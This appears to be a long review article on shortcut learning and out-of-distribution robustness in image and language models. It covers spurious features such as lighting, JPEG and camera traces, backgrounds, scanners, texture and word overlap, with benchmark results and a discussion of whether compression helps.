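# Out-of-distribution robustness of compressed representations and the brittleness caused by spurious features

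## Core features, spurious features and what compression means

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data that differ from its training data. Models often lack it because ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the right answer in the training set, including features that stop predicting it in another hospital or with another camera. Compression is one proposed remedy, since a model that keeps less information about its inputs should have less irrelevant information to depend on. How well this works depends on what the model compresses and which features looked relevant during training.

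### A factory with two lamps

This section uses an invented example to define its terms. A factory that makes metal brackets wants a model to tell sound ones from defective ones in photographs. Its engineers collect 10,000 photographs. A camera on the main line photographs most sound brackets under a white lamp. Inspectors take suspect brackets to a repair bench and photograph them under a yellow lamp. Yellow light appears in the photographs of 2,500 of the 2,900 defective brackets but only 100 of the 7,100 sound ones.

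A crack in the metal is a core feature, a property whose relation to the label stays the same across settings. Yellow light is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in these photographs but not reliably elsewhere. If maintenance staff swap the yellow lamp for a white one, cracks look the same, but colour no longer carries any information about defects. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model later receives is called a distribution shift, and the later data are called out-of-distribution. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalise the distinction between core and spurious features in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* by splitting the input x into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label y, the distribution of the core part, P(x_core | y), is the same in training and testing, but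 the distribution of the spurious part, P(x_spurious | y), changes.

Whether lighting is spurious depends on how it relates to the label in the data. If a second factory photographed every bracket under a lamp chosen by coin toss, the lamp would still alter every pixel, but it would be statistically independent of the label, which would make it a nuisance. Mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, measures the difference. In the first factory, a photograph's label has 0.87 bits of uncertainty on average, and knowing the lamp removes 0.58 of them, compared with none in the second.

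A single photograph cannot show whether a feature is core or spurious, and a pooled dataset may not show it either. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is a judgement about settings outside the data. They add that the usual practice of shuffling all examples together before splitting them removes the best available clue, which is how the correlation varies between sources.

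Photographs also contain details specific to one example, such as a grease smudge in the corner of a single frame. A model can fit that frame by associating the label with the smudge, but this is memorisation and does not help it label other brackets.

A decision rule based on a spurious feature is a shortcut. The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped together failures previously known by names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have solved the task. The network learned position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when stars and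 moons could appear anywhere. Only the changed layout could reveal which rule the network had learned, because all three rules work on images like the training ones.

Average accuracy hides shortcuts for the same reason. Suppose the factory's model, tested on another 10,000 photographs with the same proportions, scores as follows.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, white lamp | 7,000 | 6,930 | 99% |
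| Defective, yellow lamp | 2,500 | 2,450 | 98% |
| Sound, yellow lamp | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Defective, white lamp | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The top two rows are the majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the next two are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 15%. A rule that ignored the metal and labelled every yellow photograph defective would also score exactly 95%. If the yellow lamp is removed and the white-lamp accuracies stay the same, the model's average accuracy drops to about 75% and it misses 85% of the defective brackets.

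### Encoding, reliance and memorisation

An engineer who complains that the model "has memorised the lamp" might mean any of three things, and each calls for its own measurement.

Before making a prediction, the model computes an internal vector Z, called the representation, from an input X, and Z may encode the lamp. The standard check is a linear probe. The engineer freezes the model, computes Z for a set of photographs and trains a linear classifier to predict the lamp from Z. The photographs need to be balanced so that lamp and label are uncorrelated. In the factory's own photographs, the two go together so often that a probe could predict the lamp correctly 95% of the time even if Z encoded only "crack" or "no crack".

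Reliance is how much a model's predictions depend on a feature. To measure reliance on the lamp's colour, one changes that colour and leaves the rest of the image alone, either by recolouring the photographs at random or by swapping the colours so that sound brackets appear in yellow light. The measure is the resulting loss of accuracy.

A model that memorises single examples is more accurate on its training set than on held-out data from the same source. This gap can't be used to find shortcuts, because a shortcut can work equally well on both sets. The rule that yellow means defective, for example, is 95% accurate on each.

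A network can encode a core feature well and still rely on a spurious one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using photographs of birds on water or land backgrounds. They trained a standard image network on data in which 95% of backgrounds matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. When every training background matched the bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set with balanced groups, recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Complexity Matters* (2024) traces this kind of gain to a shift in last-layer weight from neurons that carry the spurious feature to neurons that carry the core one, so reliance on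 the spurious feature can fall even if it remains in the representation.

Both measurements have pitfalls. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below, and made the digit the spurious feature. They point out that blacking out the digit does not neutralise it, because a nearly empty patch looks more like a 1 than a 0. Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. When the harder objects were coats and dresses and the correlation was perfect in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group, yet a probe could still tell coats from dresses. The probe did about as well as a network that had seen only the digits, which reached 92.1% on the same garments after last-layer retraining. A probe can therefore succeed by using generic visual features that did not develop through training on the task.

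The core feature also may not be there to recover. The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) implies that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary practice of minimising average loss over the training examples, learns core features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations.

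### Four senses of compression

Researchers use "compressed" for at least four properties of a model.

In information theory, a representation Z is compressed if it holds few bits about the input X, meaning that I(X;Z) is small. In the first factory, a representation that records only the lamp holds 0.83 bits per photograph, while one that records only whether the bracket is cracked holds 0.87, assuming every defect is a visible crack. The information bottleneck is a training objective that penalises I(X;Z) and rewards information about the label.

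In a geometric sense, compression concerns how the vectors Z are arranged. They have low rank if they vary along only a few independent directions, and they form tight class clusters if examples with the same label lie close together. Barsbey and colleagues measure clustering as one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so a value near 1 means each class has shrunk almost to a point.

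Description length is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the training labels given the model. The lamp rule takes very few bits to state, but it gets 500 of the 10,000 labels wrong, and specifying those exceptions takes roughly 2,900 bits. A flawless crack detector therefore has a shorter total only if it takes less than about 2,900 bits more to state than the lamp rule. With 100,000 photographs in the same proportions, that limit rises to about 29,000 bits.

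In engineering practice, compression usually means using few weights or storing them at low precision. Pruning sets weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Barsbey and colleagues score a network's prunability by removing whole neurons or filters, amounting to between 10% and 90% of its parameters, and measuring the share of its test accuracy that remains.

A model can be compressed in one of these senses and not in another. A rank-one representation stored as a single 32-bit number can take more than four billion values, enough to give every photograph in the factory its own code. Tight clusters can also keep every example distinct, because points can lie very close together without coinciding; shrinking all distances by an invertible map leaves I(X;Z) unchanged. A network with nine-tenths of its weights pruned may still preserve detailed information about its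 input, while a very large network at full precision may reduce each photograph to one bit. We therefore can't infer much about the robustness of networks with small I(X;Z) from the robustness of pruned networks.

### The standard test sets

Most experiments on this subject use a handful of datasets with known spurious features. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up three of them in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

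The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on ocean or lake backgrounds (1,057 on water and 56 on land), and 95% of landbirds appear on forest backgrounds (3,498 on land and 184 on water). In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour (blond or dark), and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the men are blond. The label determines which attribute is core and which is spurious, and papers differ on this. Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one.

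In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences tended to use "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in contradictions, so a negation word predicts that label. Dividing each of the three labels into pairs with and without negation gives six groups.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, has 450,000 comments, 269,038 of them for training. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

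In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly the label is associated with the spurious feature in each of the four datasets. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect match. The lamp in the first factory would score 0.88. The table's accuracies for the first three datasets are ERM results from Sagawa and colleagues. The whole CivilComments row comes from Yang and colleagues, who used a smaller training set than the one in *WILDS*.

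| Test set | Training examples | Smallest group | Cramér's V | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 0.87 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 0.31 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 0.25 | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 1,003 | 0.19 | – | 63.2% |

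The three image and sentence models of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group, so the low test scores come with a large memorisation gap. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses "memorizing" in this informal sense, to mean fitting minority examples perfectly in training through patterns that fail on new examples.

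The strength of a spurious correlation does not by itself predict how low worst-group accuracy will be. CelebA has a much weaker correlation than Waterbirds but a lower worst-group score. Rarity also matters, because a model can fail on a scarce group without using any shortcut. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI and CivilComments mainly as cases of imbalance, in which some attributes or labels are scarce. Results also vary with training settings, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the table, 69.1% in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues and 73.8% in the experiment of Kirichenko and colleagues, who generated their own version of the data. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, which would matter to a factory that pays for every false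 alarm. The datasets are still in use. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) evaluates on the same four, with the same training sizes as in the table.

In Coloured MNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues, by contrast, the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and testing. The images are handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit would score 75%. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, far below chance. A model that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test. Other papers use the same or a similar name for variants with more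 classes and different proportions.

### The hypothesis and the main reason for doubt

The hypothesis under test is that compression makes a model more robust to distribution shift. The argument for it is clearest for nuisances and example-specific detail. In the second factory, storing the lamp takes one bit per photograph and gives no information about the label, so any pressure to save bits should lead the model to discard it. The grease smudge helps with only one photograph.

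A spurious feature, by contrast, is relevant to the label in the training data. Suppose a representation of Coloured MNIST has room for only one bit. Using it to encode the digit's shape gives about 0.19 bits of information about the label, because some labels are flipped, while using it to encode colour gives about 0.39 bits across the two pooled training environments. The best one-bit summary of the training data therefore keeps the colour and discards the shape, and predictions based on it are wrong nine times out of ten in the test environment.

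Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same worry about limiting a model's capacity, because spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon, so favoring simple solutions can mean favoring shortcuts. Six years later, Barsbey and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether robustness and efficiency conflict or support each other.

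## Lighting, camera traces and backgrounds as shortcuts in image models

Photographs of different subjects often differ in ways that have nothing to do with the subjects. Sports photographers use long lenses, a wildlife camera records the same clearing for months, and every hospital has its own scanners. A model can use any of the resulting differences between images as a shortcut, like the yellow lamp in the factory. As with the lamp, probes test whether the model encodes the property, and changing the property tests whether the model relies on it.

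### Traces of the camera and the file

Some spurious features are invisible to people. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file discards fine detail, and the quality setting leaves faint patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation for use in other tasks. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection labelled by subject, and assigned JPEG settings at random so that the setting was unrelated to the subject. They then trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder to predict the setting. The best probes were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six options. The strongest traces were in contrastive vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching images to captions. Self-supervised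 encoders, which learn from images alone, generally had the weakest traces.

Vision-language encoders also retain traces of the camera that took a photograph. The team collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with records of the camera and its settings. People may use some cameras mainly for certain subjects, so the researchers masked the central 95% of each image before probing. The probe still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time on every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time on some, compared with 11% for guessing.

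To test whether encoders rely on camera traces, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. For each query photograph, an encoder should place the other photograph of the same subject closer than any photograph of a different one. One encoder did this almost perfectly when the photographs of different subjects came from the other type of camera. When they came from the same type as the query photograph, its success rate fell below 85%, because photographs of different subjects from similar cameras sometimes lay closer together in the representation than two photographs of the same subject.

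### Why encoders pick up the traces

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict labels and captions in the training data. The first of their two measures, metadata prediction, uses the accuracy of a linear probe to measure how well an encoder's representations encode camera or file settings.

The second measure is semantic distraction. Suppose a test image shows a dog, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it by looking up the most similar training images. In the favourable setup, only the training images of dogs have the same JPEG settings as the test image. In the unfavourable setup, only the other training images do. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy between the setups, and it is zero if JPEG settings have no effect. For cameras, the score is the corresponding difference in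 success on the 730 pairs. The score measures reliance only for a classifier that uses overall similarity. An output layer trained on the same representation might learn to ignore the JPEG traces.

The natural correlation between JPEG settings and subject is small. Cramér's V is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, compared with 0.88 for the lamp in the factory. Encoders of four designs encoded more metadata, and were more affected by it, when trained on the larger set. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets also differ in size and number of classes. Cramér's V is also biased upwards when there are many classes. Without a correction, independent labels would give about 0.03 in the smaller set and 0.04 in the larger.

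The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. The researchers combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing colour to make 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Cramér's V in the resulting data roughly equals p, so they could set the strength of the correlation directly. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each version of the data.

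Even at p = 100%, the shortcut is a poor substitute for recognising objects. Each JPEG setting covers about 45 classes, so it supplies about 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify a class, and a model that used only the JPEG setting would be right about 2% of the time. The networks still learned the shortcut. As p rose, the probe predicted JPEG settings more accurately and the distraction score increased. With no correlation, the probe's accuracy was close to chance and lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet.

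Accuracy on the ordinary test images barely changed at weak correlations but dropped clearly at strong ones. It rose on test images recompressed with the same pairing of classes and settings. The two test sets show identical objects and differ only in compression, so these results directly show that the model relies on compression. At p = 100%, images of two example classes were almost completely mixed in the representation, and their JPEG settings separated them better than their subject did.

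The correlation involved only JPEG settings, yet the networks also became better at encoding resizing, aperture and camera manufacturer. They seem to have become generally sensitive to fine pixel detail. All the networks encoded the traces in their early layers. Probe accuracy then fell in the deeper layers of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with a strong correlation. The researchers obtained similar results with vision transformers, and when they used image size instead of compression as the shortcut.

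They also tested camera settings, using about 40 million captioned web images from the LAION collection that come with camera records. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the correlation between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166; the middle value reflects the natural data. Networks trained on the most correlated subset consistently had the highest distraction scores and the lowest accuracy at recognising subjects. Those trained on the least correlated subset had the highest accuracy and tended to have the lowest distraction scores. The probes for camera settings showed no clear pattern, so this experiment is better evidence that the correlation affects how much networks rely on camera settings than that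 it affects how much they encode them.

Training on synthetic images does not remove sensitivity to metadata. A network trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings, was about as sensitive as one trained on the original ImageNet, presumably because the generator had reproduced traces from its own training data.

### Removing the traces

Data augmentation can weaken a shortcut by randomly altering each training image while keeping its label, which makes the altered property less useful for predicting the label. Stojnić and colleagues found that removing any augmentation from a standard set usually made a ResNet-50 more sensitive to metadata. Adding blur reduced its sensitivity to file processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes ("colour jitter") and conversion to greyscale reduced both.

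Another way is to modify an encoder after it has been trained. The team added a linear layer to the representation. They then alternated ten times between training a classifier to predict JPEG settings and training the layer to make those predictions uninformative while keeping its output close to the original representation. Although the procedure used only JPEG labels, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera used.

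The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Probe and recognition figures are percentages, and distraction scores are in percentage points.

| Measure | Guessing | Standard training | Added augmentation | Adversarial layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: JPEG setting | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Probe: resizing | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
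| Probe: camera manufacturer | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Distraction: JPEG setting | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction: resizing | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction: camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognition of the subject | – | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

With both methods, JPEG distraction almost disappears, but the probe still does better than chance. Reliance on JPEG traces falls much more than the encoding of them. Recognition accuracy on ordinary images drops by 1.7 points.

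Augmentation also improved accuracy on out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet. It rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other corruptions), from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains probably don't come only from the loss of camera traces, because training on greyscale images also helps a network with sketches. The adversarial layer is a better test of the effect of camera traces, since its training involved only JPEG settings. It helped in many cases, especially with the encoders most sensitive to metadata, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

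### New places and new light

The best-known story about a lighting shortcut is probably a legend. In the story, an army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Nobody has produced the original study, and retellings disagree about the details.

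A wildlife camera trap stays in one place and photographs animals that set it off, so a model trained on its images sees the same background again and again. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites and tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

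The experiment shows that the model relied on something specific to the training sites, but it did not isolate what that was or test what the model encoded. Later papers often treat the result as proof that the model had learned the backgrounds. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) attributes the gap largely to repeated backgrounds. However, Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on images cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. Its error rate still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% at new sites, a larger relative increase than with the full images. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and lighting, with some using infrared and others a white flash.

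More recent models do better at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for a model tested on images from 227 separate camera stations in Gabon. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a classifier for African species was 90.1% accurate on 27,678 out-of-distribution images, with accuracy between 89.4% and 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland. This consistency makes heavy reliance on any one habitat unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in all three.

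Other researchers built tests that deliberately vary lighting and viewpoint. ImageNet-C, from 2019, includes artificial changes in brightness. ObjectNet, from the same year, shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and recognition models of the time did 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended the approach of ImageNet-C to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Across nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, severe darkening lowered accuracy on a general test of visual questions by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which looks much less drastic, lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, such as resampling the image, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

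Digitally darkening an image does not fully reproduce a change in real lighting. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by photographing ImageNet pictures on a monitor with the room lights on or off and with different camera settings. The paper found that the usual digital augmentations do not cover these shifts. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a follow-up dataset of 192,000 photographs, which uses objects that, unlike the monitor, do not emit light, and covers a wider range of lighting.

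All these tests vary the lighting independently of the correct answer, so they measure how robust a model is to lighting as a nuisance. A model could pass all of them and still use yellow light as a sign of a defect if yellow light predicted defects in its training data.

### Hospitals and scanners

In medicine, the source of an image can be a strong predictor of the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examines chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other two. A network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images, so the X-rays contain strong cues to their source. In three of five comparisons, pneumonia detectors did significantly worse at outside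 hospitals than at the hospitals that supplied their training data. The drop is consistent with reliance on these cues, although patients and equipment also differed between hospitals.

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and laboratories differ in their stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten foundation models, which are large general-purpose encoders, trained on scans of such slides. Its robustness index compares the influence of cancer type with that of the medical centre among each image's 50 nearest neighbours in the representation. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one, which means that cancer type had more influence than the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the same work, reports that a classifier could predict the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy for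 all but one model.

These figures show that the representations encode the medical centre an image came from. The mistakes are evidence that the models also rely on this information. When a model's representation led to the wrong cancer type, the cause tended to be similar-looking images from the same centre. The effect on a patient's diagnosis would depend on the classifier that a hospital built on top of the representation.

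A larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, also summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, covered 20 models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from one centre to another, even when the two were combined. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten such models and evaluates them on tissue from 34 medical centres, with 28 biological classes.

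### The dispute over texture

Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than a background or a scanner, because it belongs to the object. An elephant's skin is a fair clue that the animal is an elephant, but a model that relies on skin alone will fail on a drawing or a statue.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant type of image model, on 1,280 images. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 only 22.1%. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81%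 of the time and was more robust to most image distortions. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that colour distortion, noise and blur during training also reduced this preference, while random cropping increased it.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this test is misleading. The texture of the second object filled the background as well as the first object's outline, and it often included parts of the second object's shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a model favors when the two conflict, which may not be the cue it depends on in ordinary images. The researchers instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only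 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape and leaves texture intact. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

The comparison is uneven because, by the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The 80% therefore overstates how well the network would do with no texture at all. The shuffling result is stronger evidence against the original claim, because a network that relied on texture should have had little trouble with images that still contained all of it.

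Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a second critique in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They showed people the original mixed images and found that viewers often disagreed about which texture each contained. They also objected to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture answers, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On their own test, which used separate and clearer images for each cue, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, which is practically neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

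All three groups measured reliance, and the original finding holds for the images it was based on. But "biased towards texture" now looks too strong as a general description of CNNs. Reliance also varies with subject matter. In experiments by Burgert and colleagues, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

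### Backgrounds in vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from far more varied images than a classifier for birds or brackets does, but many objects in everyday photographs still appear with typical backgrounds, such as fire hydrants in streets.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these links matter. For each type of object, a language model listed things that often appear near it, and an object detector ranked photographs of the object by how clearly each of those things was present. The researchers then asked vision-language models whether the object was in the photographs at the two ends of each ranking, and kept the cue that made the biggest difference to their answers. They repeated the procedure with photographs without the object to see how often the models reported it anyway. The table shows averages over the object types in COCO, a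 collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object found, cue present | Object found, cue absent | False detection, cue present | False detection, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

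Qwen3.5, the newest of the five models, had the smallest gap in finding objects on COCO. It did less well on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where its score fell from 97.0% to 83.3% without the cue.

Keeping only the strongest cue for each object makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical cue. Photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being small or partly hidden. Those reasons can't explain the false detections, because the object isn't in those images. In another test, the researchers deleted the parts of the image that contained the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Together, these results are good evidence that models rely on the cues.

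The researchers told the models to ignore misleading backgrounds and even named the strongest cue for each object, but this did little to close the gaps. The image encoder is part of the problem. Simple classifiers trained on its output, with no language model involved, also scored about 6 points lower on average without the usual surroundings. The encoder's output therefore carries information about context that even a simple classifier learns to rely on.

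*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected mistakes that GPT-4o had made on questions about photographs, kept those traceable to a spurious correlation, and generated ten new images for each. The resulting 1,364 questions cover 124 correlations. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Because the questions were built from one model's errors, this score is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in normal use. Further training on synthetic examples of some of the correlations raised accuracy to 78.4% on correlations left out of the training.

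## Word overlap, sentence patterns and answer length as shortcuts in language models

The people who write and label text datasets introduce spurious features into them. The best-studied examples come from natural language inference, the task behind the MultiNLI dataset. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is "neutral" if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

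### Clues in the hypothesis

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in MultiNLI and its predecessor SNLI. For each premise, they had to write one hypothesis per label, which encouraged routines such as using negation in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that workers also often created entailments by leaving out details such as gender or number, and neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose. The instructions may have contributed, since SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment with a sentence about animals outdoors, and "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly associated with that label.

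Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MultiNLI's, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

The researchers then tested three models that read both sentences. The most accurate, DIIN, scored 87.6% on the MultiNLI pairs that the simple classifier had got right and 64.1% on the others. The gap suggests that DIIN relied on the same clues, although the second group may be harder for other reasons. Discarding the easy pairs would not solve the problem, because if all contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

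*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also guess the labels of hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the models may share some writing habits. Negation is still a strong clue in the human-written data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model's confidence averaged 0.84 for contradictions, 0.62 for neutral pairs and 0.58 for entailments.

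### The word-overlap rule

An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, so word overlap between the two sentences becomes a clue to entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,158 with entailment and only 261 without it, so a model can do well by relying on overlap.

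The HANS test set contains as many pairs that break the word-overlap rule as pairs that obey it. For example, it pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise, but in the premise the actor paid the doctor. HANS also tests two narrower rules, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (a subsequence) or a complete grammatical unit within it (a constituent).

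McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on MultiNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. On HANS, it scored 95–99% on pairs where the rules give the right answer, but only 16%, 4% and 16% on pairs where they give the wrong one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time and did about equally well whether or not the premise entailed the hypothesis, so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT did so much worse on pairs without entailment.

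BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, though it probably had the grammar to handle them. It does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require a model to find the subject. As with the birds on water backgrounds, a model can encode a core feature without relying on it.

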